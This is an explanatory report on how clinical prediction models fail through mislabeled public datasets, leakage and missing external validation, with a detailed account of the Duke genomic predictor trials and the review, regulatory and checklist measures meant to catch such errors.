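*Evaluating machine learning models for stroke prediction based on clinical variables* (2025), published in *Frontiers in Neurology*, used the Kaggle stroke file. It compared five kinds of model and reported a highest accuracy of 95.11%. The test set had 1,022 records, of which 50 were strokes. The paper's counts of right and wrong predictions can be set beside a rule that answers "no stroke" for everybody:

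| Model | Strokes found (of 50) | False alarms (of 972) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no stroke" | 0 | 0 | 95.11% |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0 | 95.11% |
| Support vector machine | 0 | 0 | 95.11% |
| Random forest | 0 | 2 | 94.91% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 1 | 3 | 94.91% |
| Gradient boosting | 1 | 4 | 94.81% |

Logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating a probability, got the highest accuracy by never predicting a stroke. The three models that sometimes predicted a stroke were slightly less accurate. The authors acknowledge that their models detected very few strokes, but they still present 95.11% as the highest accuracy in the abstract.

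Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.836, so it tended to give higher scores to the people recorded as having had a stroke. A lower cut-off would have found some of them. Whether the ranking would hold for real patients depends on where the records came from.

The authors say they balanced the training data by copying stroke records until they made up half of the total. The average risk in such data is 50%, so a logistic regression with the usual cut-off of 50% should flag a large share of people. The original data, with 4.9% strokes, would normally produce a model that flags nobody, so the reported results may come from models trained without the balancing step.

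Copying records before splitting the data can also cause leakage. Each of the 249 stroke records in this file would then appear about 20 times, and almost every stroke in the test set would have copies in the training set. A flexible model could identify those strokes by memorizing the training records. The paper's literature review cites accuracies from 82% to 98.6% for stroke predictors built on public data, and one possible reason for the wide range is whether records were copied before or after the split.

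The authors also noticed that only 9.7% of the records listed high blood pressure, and wrote that this probably reflected a community sample. The file's documentation does not establish that the sample came from the community.

### Replies, retractions and signs of clinical use

Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers. One author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. *Scientific Reports* retracted that author's paper in April 2026 because the authors could not supply information about the data's origin or accuracy.

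By 10 July, journals had retracted seven papers that used the two files, according to QUT. Springer Nature and MDPI had each published 11 papers that used the files, and Elsevier had published nine. All three publishers said they were investigating. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on users to describe their own data and that the files did not break its terms. The spokesperson said synthetic data was legitimate for developing and comparing methods but was not meant as primary evidence for medical research.

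The stroke file was still online at the end of July, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*. A preprint posted that month justified using it on the grounds that more than 100 research articles had done so. That figure came from the work that criticised the file.

Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one model. The evidence Retraction Watch describes consists of authors' own statements. One paper said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third that the team was introducing its model at a local heart clinic. These statements do not show how many patients the models assessed or what happened to those patients.

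A further 11 models had become computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke calculators, were still public, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. About 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations, but no policy document cited any of them.

The models are more likely to have influence through review articles, 86 of which cited them. Barnett calls this a "laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to check the original data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, included more studies that used data from Kaggle (ten) than electronic health records (three) or disease registries (two). The review does not make clear which Kaggle files these studies used, so some may be sound.

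### Photographs and fingerprints with doubtful labels

Image collections can have the same problem. In December 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a paper on a stroke detector trained on Kaggle photographs of people with drooping faces. Barnett and Gibson found that many of the photographs showed Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke. Others showed film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. A model that learned to recognise a drooping face would score well on held-out photographs from this collection, because they have the same wrong diagnosis as the training photographs.

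The journal retracted the paper on 29 June 2026. Kaggle had not acted on Barnett's complaint that the collection was scientific nonsense, but removed it after a dental journal complained that some of the pictures infringed its copyright.

A larger case involves more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces, half of them labelled autistic. Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, collected them in 2019 from websites about autism. Nobody can confirm any child's diagnosis without identifying the child. In December 2025, The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* reported that at least 90 publications cite a version of the collection and that Springer Nature planned 38 retractions.

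Kaggle had taken the photographs down by 2022, but Piosenka put them on Google Drive, and two other users posted what appear to be replicas on Kaggle. Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, contrasts Kaggle with the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy, where full-time staff validate all new data before sharing them.

More than a dozen papers since 2023 have reported high accuracy in predicting blood type from fingerprints, according to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026). Researchers in Australia say the images appear to come from a single collection that contains no blood types. If they are right, somebody added the blood type labels without knowing the true types.

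Labels with no connection to the images behave like shuffled labels, so high accuracy would be evidence of a leak or an artefact. For example, images of one finger, all labelled with the same invented blood type, might be split between the training and test sets.

Some authors acknowledge that the origin of their data is uncertain. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used 1,000 records that list markers for cystic fibrosis, sickle-cell disease and cancer side by side. Its authors state that they cannot confirm whether the measurements came from real patients, and they use the file only as a benchmark for comparing methods.

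### Sixty studies of the same 400 patients

Even a genuine public dataset can give misleading results if too many teams use it. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review of 169 studies, found that 60 used the same 400-case dataset or a direct copy of it. These 60 studies are not independent replications, because they all draw their test patients from the same 400 people.

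Suppose a predictor is right about 380 of the 400, or 95%. A test set of 80 picked at random from the 400 has about a 1% chance of containing none of the 20 errors, in which case the predictor scores 100%. If 60 teams each pick a test set in this way, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 46%. A reader who sees only the best result will overestimate the predictor, although no team did anything wrong.

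The review also found that all 70 studies that used public benchmark data identified patients who already had a disease instead of predicting future disease, which is usually harder. The studies that predicted future disease used sources such as registries and groups of patients followed over time.

### Counts of leakage across fields

The best-known count of leakage comes from a 2023 survey by Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University. They collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own field, and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By 2024 their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

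These totals don't show how common the errors are, because they cover only fields in which somebody has looked for them. The list can grow because more people are checking, even if errors are no more frequent. The totals also don't show how much the errors changed each paper's score. Kapoor and Narayanan measured that effect for one topic, civil war prediction. After they corrected the errors, complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

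*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a 2020 review, covered 51 studies from the first months of the pandemic. Several used open data from Kaggle or GitHub, often without stating the version or date, so the reviewers could not tell how far the datasets overlapped. Three studies did not make clear where their COVID-19 data came from. In a later edition, the reviewers judged only seven of 606 new models potentially useful.

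In 2021, Roberts and colleagues reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 62 papers that passed their quality screening, none described a model they judged fit for clinical use. One cause was that researchers merged public image collections. A team combines several collections and posts the result under a new name. Another team then adds one of the original collections to it without realising the images are already there, and a random split can put the same scan in both the training and test sets.

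Merging datasets also meant that a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults. One popular set of comparison images came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults.

### How many models get an external test

External validation can expose many of these problems if the new data come from an independent and documented source. It used to be rare. A 2019 survey by Kim and colleagues found that 31 of 516 recent studies of AI for medical images (6%) had tested their models on external data.

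Models that get an external test usually score lower on it. A 2022 review by Yu and colleagues covered 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, of which 70 (81%) did worse on external data than on the original data, and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. These drops can't be attributed to bad test data alone, since scores also fall when the new patients are different or harder to diagnose. Teams that expect a poor result may also be less likely to run the test or publish it.

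Much recent work still lacks external validation. *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis*, a 2026 review, rated 89.9% of studies at high risk of bias in how they evaluated their models, for reasons including poor handling of missing data, possible overfitting and a lack of external validation. In cancer research, Whittle, Legha and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of External Validation Studies Needs Improvement*, found shortcomings in reports of external validation.

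### Reporting gaps and error rates

Most of these surveys measure how well researchers reported or designed their studies. A rating of "high risk of bias" means that a study's methods could have distorted its measured accuracy. It does not show whether they did, or by how much. Similarly, a file that scores zero on provenance could still hold good data. The case against the two Kaggle files is stronger because their records also contain odd patterns.

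In a 2023 study, White and colleagues collected 306,888 AUC values from about 97,000 abstracts in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. If researchers reported every result, the values should form a smooth curve. Instead there were too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. Researchers commonly start to call a model acceptable, good or excellent at these thresholds.

Trying several analyses and reporting the best one would produce this pattern. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.78, and its measured AUC varies between test sets with a standard deviation of 0.03. One test has about a 25% chance of reaching 0.80. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 77%. The excess suggests that many published values are too high, but we cannot tell from it which ones.

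Measuring an error rate requires checking the data or code of a defined group of studies. The audit of drug-response methods and the check of recorded sex against gene activity both did this. No comparable rate exists yet for Kaggle's medical datasets. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 of them to find out, in Barnett's words, "is this an enormous problem, or were we just unlucky".

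## Reviews, trials and regulators: what stops a flawed predictor before patients

Journals, university committees, funders and regulators can all catch a flawed predictor before doctors act on it. In the Duke case, most of them let the predictors through, and later inquiries recorded what each had reviewed.

### Three trials that let a predictor choose the drug

Between 2007 and 2010 Duke ran three trials in which a genomic predictor helped to choose patients' chemotherapy. The Institute of Medicine's *Gene Expression–Based Tests Developed at Duke University and Used in Clinical Trials* (2012) gives these figures:

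| Patients | Choice of drug | Start | Planned | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin or pemetrexed | February 2007 | 80 | 47 |
| Early lung cancer, after surgery | Pemetrexed or vinorelbine, added to cisplatin | October 2007 | 117 | 24 |
| Early breast cancer, before surgery | Doxorubicin or docetaxel | April 2008 | 270 | 56 |

The enrolments add up to 127, but *Learning from the Duke Case and the IOM Translational Omics Report* (Baggerly, 2012) gives a total of 117, and nobody has explained the difference. According to The Cancer Letter's *ORI's Deal with Potti Doesn't Address The Role Duke Deans Played*, the consent form told patients that in initial studies the predictor seemed to pick an effective drug with about 80% accuracy.

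Neither lung trial had supporting evidence from lung tumours. The Duke team had tested the cisplatin signature on ovarian cancer cell lines and ovarian tumours. The only published test of the pemetrexed signature used 17 lung cancer cell lines, and the team does not appear to have published the vinorelbine signature.

Potti knew that the evidence for the pemetrexed predictor was thin. In a March 2008 grant application, he wrote that it was "probably a little bit premature" to use it to sort patients, although the trial using it had opened five months earlier. The April 2008 version of the trial protocol said that the pemetrexed and vinorelbine models had been validated with an accuracy above 85%, but mentioned only cell lines. The Institute of Medicine suggests that somebody may have confused validation in cell lines with validation in patients.

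### Journals, committees and the ethics board

A statistician could have spotted errors in the 2006 *Nature Medicine* paper without any data. The paper it cited for its main method describes a different one. It also attributed p-values from a simple regression to the log-rank test, which compares survival times. The Institute of Medicine could not establish whether a statistician had reviewed the paper, but called whatever statistical review took place inadequate.

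Journals also had a second chance to catch the errors when Baggerly and Coombes wrote to them. *Nature Medicine* printed their first letter but rejected a second in 2008. The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* declined a letter about the cisplatin paper, and *Lancet Oncology* declined one about the European breast cancer study. By October 2011 other papers had cited the *Nature Medicine* article 306 times.

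At Duke, a protocol committee judged the scientific merit of each trial, but it apparently relied on the journals' decisions to publish, so it added no separate check. Duke's cancer centre would normally have overseen the trials, but the university's genomics institute ran them instead. The board that monitored them included a member who had worked with the lead investigators on closely related research. The outcomes did not go into a secure database, so the investigators could have looked up each patient's outcome.

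Co-authors did not report the problems either. Duke later contacted 162 people who had written 40 papers with Potti. Two-thirds of those papers needed a full or partial retraction, but none of the 162 had asked for one before Duke contacted them.

The ethics board had to decide whether the trials needed an investigational device exemption, the FDA's permission to use an unapproved device in research. It decided they did not, because it understood that the FDA did not count a formula as a device, and because the trials used the predictors only to choose between standard drugs.

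In October 2009 the FDA told Potti that the trials needed its approval. Potti wrote back in December with some changes and asked whether they still needed it. The FDA has no record of receiving the letter, and the ethics board took the FDA's silence as permission. The Institute of Medicine thinks the FDA would probably have asked for validation data and a locked-down predictor if it had reviewed the trials, and so might have stopped them.

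The argument about standard drugs holds if a predictor is no better than chance, but not if it is reversed. Suppose two drugs each help 40% of patients, and whether one works is independent of whether the other does. Exactly one drug works for 48% of patients, and the choice matters only for them. Choosing by coin flip helps 40% of all patients. A predictor that picks the right drug for 70% of that 48% raises the figure to about 50%. If its labels are reversed, it picks the wrong drug for 70% of them, and only about 30% of all patients respond. Duke has argued that the trials harmed nobody, but that depends on whether the predictors tended to pick the wrong drug, and Baggerly and Coombes had found reversed labels in the data for several of the drugs.

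### The outside review of late 2009

In September 2009 Baggerly and Coombes published their reanalysis, and the National Cancer Institute (NCI) told Duke of its own concerns. In October Duke suspended the trials. Its ethics board hired two outside statisticians and asked them whether the Duke team had answered the criticisms and whether the methods remained valid.

While the reviewers were working, the Duke team posted the data for the 59 ovarian tumours, and Baggerly and Coombes found that all 59 were mislabelled. Baggerly sent Duke a report on 9 November and wrote in the covering letter that the sensitivity, sample and gene labels were all wrong, and that this could lead doctors to give patients the wrong treatment.

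Duke's reviewers never saw Keith Baggerly's critique of the predictors. Nevins asked Duke's leaders to withhold it, and they agreed because they thought it might bias the review. Samuel Reich (2011), in *Cancer trial errors revealed*, reported the university's admission more than a year later. Duke did give the reviewers the faulty data, according to Goldberg, Baggerly and Coombes (2011), but the reviewers did not question whether the data were correct.

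In December the reviewers called the approach "viable and likely to succeed" in a report that Goldberg (2010) obtained through a freedom of information request. They also warned that they had found no description of the methods detailed enough to repeat the work, and had to read the computer code to find out what the team had done. They repeated the team's assurance that no trial was using the pemetrexed signature, although one was.

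Goldberg also asked three statisticians from outside the dispute to read the report. Giovanni Parmigiani of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute pointed out that the trial software adjusted its predictions using 73 reference samples, and that the reviewers had no clinical information for those samples. The reviewers had therefore assessed the procedure for making predictors, not the predictors used to choose patients' drugs.

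Duke restarted the trials early in 2010. The reviewers had assessed whether the method was sound but assumed the data were correct, and most of the faults were in the data. The Institute of Medicine estimated that a thorough review would have taken four to six weeks of intensive work. Sally Kornbluth, one of the deans responsible, later said that directing the reviewers to Baggerly or to the NCI's statistician would have changed the outcome.

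### The NCI and the lung metagene score

The NCI came to a different conclusion about a related predictor because it withheld the patients' outcomes and then ran the code itself. The lung metagene score, published by Potti, Nevins and colleagues in 2006, was meant to predict which patients with early lung cancer would relapse after surgery. A national group of cancer hospitals proposed a large trial that would use the score to determine who got chemotherapy.

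*Summary of comments of Dr. Lisa McShane* (2011) describes how the NCI's statisticians evaluated the proposal. They did not trust the published validation because the team had not kept its training and test samples strictly apart. They therefore sent gene readings from about 150 tumours to Potti and withheld the patients' outcomes. Potti predicted high or low risk for each patient. Patients predicted to be at low risk died sooner than those predicted to be at high risk, and the difference was close to statistical significance.

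The statisticians saw that, after this result, the same test could not fairly be used again. The Duke team now knew that its predictions pointed the wrong way, so it could improve its score by reversing most of them. Suppose a model is right about 45 of 100 patients. Reversing 70 of its predictions at random gives 52 correct on average, and reversing all of them gives 55, although neither change adds any information about the patients.

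The NCI let Potti look for the cause of the failure. After several attempts, one analysis gave a result in the right direction. Potti said that the only change was to adjust the readings from each laboratory separately. The NCI found that about 70% of the predictions had flipped for the 100 or so tumours that were new to Duke, compared with 20% to 30% for the roughly 50 tumours Duke already had. A genuine correction could produce this difference if the new tumours came from laboratories with larger batch effects. The statisticians found it puzzling, but the Duke team assured them that the model had not changed.

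The NCI approved the trial on condition that the score had no influence on treatment, so no patient would be worse off if the score was worthless. Doctors would assign chemotherapy at random, neither they nor their patients would see the score, and the researchers would compare it with the outcomes later.

After Baggerly and Coombes published their reanalysis, the NCI asked for the data and code behind the improved result, and reran them early in 2010. Goldberg and colleagues quote the findings from its internal documents:

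- Two runs of the program on the same data with the same settings put about 20% of patients in different risk groups on average, and up to 40% for some pairs of runs.
- The NCI's predictions agreed with those Duke had submitted for 46% to 52% of patients, about as often as coin flips would.
- Adjusting each laboratory's readings separately did not produce the improvement that had persuaded the NCI to approve the trial.

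The program rebuilt the model each time it ran, and some of the steps were random. The Duke team replied that the predictor was still locked down because its settings had never changed. The NCI rejected this definition. Many sound methods, including the random forest, use random steps, but the researcher builds the model once, saves it and applies the saved version to every patient. With the Duke program, a patient's risk group could change from one run to the next.

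In May 2010 the NCI had the score removed from the trial, which was planned for 1,525 patients. McShane later clarified that the version in the trial had apparently been locked down before the trial began, but that nobody could link it to a version that had passed a test. By January 2011 the trial had fully registered 24 patients. This is the score for which the Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had switched patients' outcomes.

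### When the code runs and the data are wrong

The NCI could demand data only for work it funded. In April 2010 it discovered that one of its grants was partly funding the cisplatin trial and asked Potti for the data and code for the cisplatin and pemetrexed signatures. Potti supplied only the cisplatin material. The Duke team said the trial linked to the grant did not use the pemetrexed test.

Potti also admitted that there was no algorithm for choosing the cell lines. The team picked them by hand and could drop apparent outliers while building the model, so nobody, including the team, could rebuild the predictor from its description.

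The rerun gave a strong link between predicted and actual sensitivity in ovarian cancer cell lines, with a p-value below 0.001, as the published paper had. But the points on its graph differed from those on the published one, and so did some of the cell lines. Potti wrote to McShane that the NCI had shown the predictor to be valid and that exact agreement with the old figures was not a major concern.

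William Barry, a Duke statistician, then looked for the original laboratory measurements. By October 2010 he had found that they differed from the ones Potti had given the NCI. With the true measurements, the link between predicted and actual sensitivity disappeared. Someone who reran the code and checked only whether it gave a good result would have passed this predictor, because the code worked and the input was false. The NCI exposed the false data by comparing each data point with the published graph and then asking for the original records.

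A request for data can also put pressure on a team before anyone analyses the data. In May 2008 Holly Dressman, a Duke co-author, was struggling with the topotecan signature for an NCI review and wrote to Nevins that it might not be real, adding, "I can just hope they don't ask for original data". The Cancer Letter published the email after it came up in a lawsuit against Duke.

The NCI also did not know about all the trials that were using such tests. It had known of doubts about the Duke signatures since 2007, but it learned of the three trials only in September 2009, when it searched a public register. That autumn it learned that the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida was using similar tests to choose drugs for women with ovarian cancer. The military was funding that trial, while an NCI grant was paying for research into whether the tests worked. The Moffitt trial stopped after four patients.

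The Duke trials finally stopped for a reason that had little to do with the data. On 16 July 2010 The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar. Three days later 31 statisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the director of the NCI about the predictors, and within days Duke suspended the trials for good. Goldberg and colleagues thought the NCI had been close to acting on the trials it had learned it was funding. That would have covered the cisplatin trial but not the breast cancer trial, which the army was funding.

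### The Institute of Medicine's sequence

The Institute of Medicine proposed a fixed order of steps in 2012:

1. Researchers build the predictor on a training set, lock down every part of it, and confirm it on samples that played no part in building it. They make the data and code available.
2. A certified laboratory turns the predictor into a working test and validates it on a further set of patient samples, without knowing the outcomes. The researchers consult the FDA before they start.
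3. Only then does the test enter a trial or a clinic, to find out whether patients do better when doctors use it.

The Duke predictors failed the first step. The 2006 paper used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours, so at least one had changed between tests. It also does not say that the team was unaware of the patients' responses when it made its predictions.

Laboratory certification would have added little, because even a laboratory that measured patients' genes correctly would have put the results into a faulty formula. US certification follows federal standards known as CLIA, which cover staff, equipment and procedures. Duke's laboratory was registered but not yet certified when it tested the predictors, and it gained its certificate while the trials were under way.

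Testing on independent samples can reveal that a predictor's measured accuracy is too high. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons from the Case Studies* (2012) examined MammaPrint, a signature that estimates the risk that a breast cancer will spread. An early study reused 78% of the samples that had gone into developing the signature. A later study used new patients, and its results suggested that the earlier ones had been too favourable. MammaPrint still received FDA clearance, and doctors got a more realistic estimate of its accuracy.

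The same review shows that a regulator can approve a test whose formula is not public. Only one of four signatures with FDA clearance had a published formula, whereas two that laboratories sold without clearance both did. The Institute of Medicine asked publicly funded researchers to release their code, but it accepted that companies may want to protect their formulas and allowed those seeking approval to submit their code to the FDA instead.

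Blinding also depends on who holds the patients' outcomes. The Duke team had them from the start in the European breast cancer study, but the NCI kept them in the lung metagene test, so nobody had to rely on the team's assurance that it was blinded. Keeping the outcomes at the NCI would also have stopped a team from altering labels, though the NCI's own records would still have had to be correct.

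### Checklists for trials and papers

The National Cancer Institute (NCI) turned these lessons into a checklist in 2013. The draft, *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in NCI-supported clinical trials* (2013), starts with how to collect and store specimens, when to reject a poor one, and how much tissue the test needs. The final version, by McShane and colleagues, has 30 criteria, which also cover the laboratory method, the model and its validation, the design of the trial, and ethical and legal questions.

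The checklist's main weakness, as its title shows, is that it covers only trials the NCI supports. Of the three Duke trials, it would have applied at most to the cisplatin trial. The other two had other sponsors, who would have had to adopt it themselves.

Two newer tools cover published research on all kinds of clinical predictors. The TRIPOD+AI guideline lists 27 items that researchers should report, including where their data came from and how they determined the outcome. PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in 2025, helps readers judge a study. It has 16 questions about how researchers built the model and 18 about how they tested it, such as whether they determined the outcome the same way for every patient.

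Both tools rely on what a paper reports. Even if a Duke paper had fully described its patients, drugs and cut-offs, a reader could not have seen that ten of the 24 docetaxel labels were wrong. The tools help more with omissions, such as the undocumented origin of the Kaggle stroke file.

The evidence that checklists change what researchers do is modest. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues (2020) compared 70 papers on prediction models, published in seven leading medical journals before and after the first TRIPOD guideline of 2015. The average share of recommended items reported rose from 74% to 76%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Papers that cited the guideline did no better than the others. Some methods improved. For example, 39% of the later papers included an external validation, eight percentage points more than before. But the study had no comparison group, so other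 changes in the field could explain that increase.

Two years was also a short time for a guideline to spread, and leading journals had less room to improve than others. Still, a checklist probably has more effect when a funder or journal will not proceed until someone has verified the answers. The NCI had that power over the lung metagene trial and used it before any patient's treatment depended on the score.

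### What US and EU law require

In the United States, legal requirements depend on who makes the test. The FDA reviews test kits and AI software that companies sell as medical devices. Most AI devices reach the market by a route that requires them to be as safe and effective as a device already on sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers of AI devices describe their test data, explain how they determined the correct answers and show that the test data are independent of the training data.

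The FDA no longer requires every model to stay fixed. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a maker can agree with the agency in advance on which parts of a model it may update and how it will test each update. This is a reasonable extension of the lock-down rule, because the model changes only in ways the FDA has already examined.

Many genomic signatures are laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs, and these get much lighter supervision. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased in the same requirements for them as for other devices. A federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025 because it found that such tests are professional services, not devices, and the FDA withdrew the rule that September. Laboratories still need CLIA certification, but certification does not require proof that a result predicts anything about the patient's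 health. The ruling makes it doubtful that the FDA could require an investigational device exemption for a trial like Duke's today.

EU law is stricter on paper. Under the regulation on diagnostic tests that took effect in 2022, a company that sells a genetic or cancer test generally needs an independent body to assess its evidence, including evidence of clinical performance. Some older tests can stay on sale without this assessment until the end of 2028. If a study's test results may guide treatment, the sponsor must get permission from a national authority before starting, so the Duke ethics board's reasoning about standard drugs would not have been enough. Hospitals may make tests for their own patients without the outside assessment if they meet certain conditions.

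The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, which include AI in tests that need outside assessment, to document where their data came from and to use training and test data that are as free of errors as possible. The Act set August 2027 as the compliance date for medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring correct labels, but an assessor who reads a summary of the data will not see a swapped column.

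### Do these demands slow down useful tests?

A common objection is that patients go without a good test while it waits for approval. Samples are scarce, and a team cannot develop its predictor on the tumours it holds back for testing. Small hospital laboratories that develop tests for rare diseases may not be able to afford to meet a regulator's requirements, and a company that must publish its formula may lose its reason to develop the test.

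Delaying a useful test harms patients, and the earlier example of two drugs gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients a year. A test that usually picks the right drug raises the response rate by about 10 percentage points, so if the hospital delays it for six months, about 10 fewer patients respond. If the test is reversed and the hospital uses it for three years before anyone notices, about 58 fewer patients respond. If those are the only two possibilities and six months is enough to tell them apart, waiting is the better choice when the chance of a reversed test is above about one in seven.

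For a test from a careful team with good records, the chance is probably far lower than that, and a long delay would be hard to justify on these grounds alone. The chance was much higher at Duke, where the published sources so often reversed the sensitive and resistant groups.

The most useful checks take less than six months. The NCI reported on the lung metagene data about twelve weeks after requesting them, and needed about eight weeks for the cisplatin signature. Both checks used existing samples and put no patient at risk. Such checks take far longer without the data and code. Baggerly and Coombes spent about 1,500 hours reconstructing the Duke analyses as outsiders, according to Goldberg. Poor records cause much of the delay that critics attribute to checking.

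A trial can also go ahead while doubts about a predictor remain, if the researchers record its results and do not act on them. The lung metagene trial could have shown in this way whether the score predicted relapse, while doctors treated their patients as they would have done without it. With this design, researchers do not have to either trust a predictor or abandon it, but it does not suit every case because it delays the benefit of a test that works.

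A good test can be developed carefully and still reach the market. The makers of Oncotype DX, a 21-gene test for breast cancer, planned a series of separate studies from the start and published the formula, and doctors use the test widely. Daniel Hayes, a breast cancer specialist, holds that personalised cancer treatment will never fulfil its promise unless researchers deal with these problems, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Point of View*. Hayes also said that few tumour tests had enough evidence behind them for direct use in patient care. The objection that strict requirements burden small laboratories is stronger, since a full regulatory review costs the same whether a test serves fifty patients or fifty thousand. These laboratories could still check a sample of their labels and let an outsider run the code, which costs much less.

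### Which check catches which error

No single check covers every error, and several fail in the same way because they rely on the data, or the authors' description of them, without verifying either. The table lists the main errors and the check most likely to find each one.

| Error | Check that catches it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcomes in the test data | Trace a random sample of labels back to the original records | Outcomes that the doctor or laboratory misjudged in the first place |
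| Swapped samples | Compare recorded sex with gene activity, and RNA with DNA | Swaps made before the laboratory divided the specimen, and wrong outcomes on the right sample |
| Copies in both training and test sets | Compare file codes, then the readings of every pair of samples | Copies whose readings differ a lot, for example after different processing |
| Batch effects that match the diagnosis | Try to predict the diagnosis from run dates, machines and empty readings | Differences in handling that nobody recorded |
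| Genes chosen with the help of test samples | Shuffle the labels and repeat every step | Unrecognised duplicates, batch effects and invented data |
| A model changed after its test | Lock it down, save it, and let an outsider hold the outcomes for a single test | Wrong labels in the outsider's own records |
| Results that the code does not produce | Have an independent statistician run the code on the data | Altered data, which the code will process without complaint |
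| Labels based on the same information as the predictor | Relabel a random sample with a better, independent method | Mistakes that the better method also makes |
| Data of unknown origin | Ask who collected the data, from whom and when, and confirm it with them | Honest errors at the source, and convincing false records |
| A model that works at only one hospital | Test it unchanged on patients from elsewhere | Errors common to both places, and patients who appear in both datasets |
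| A predictor that steers patients to the worse drug | Run the first trial without showing doctors the result | Wrong outcomes recorded during the trial itself |
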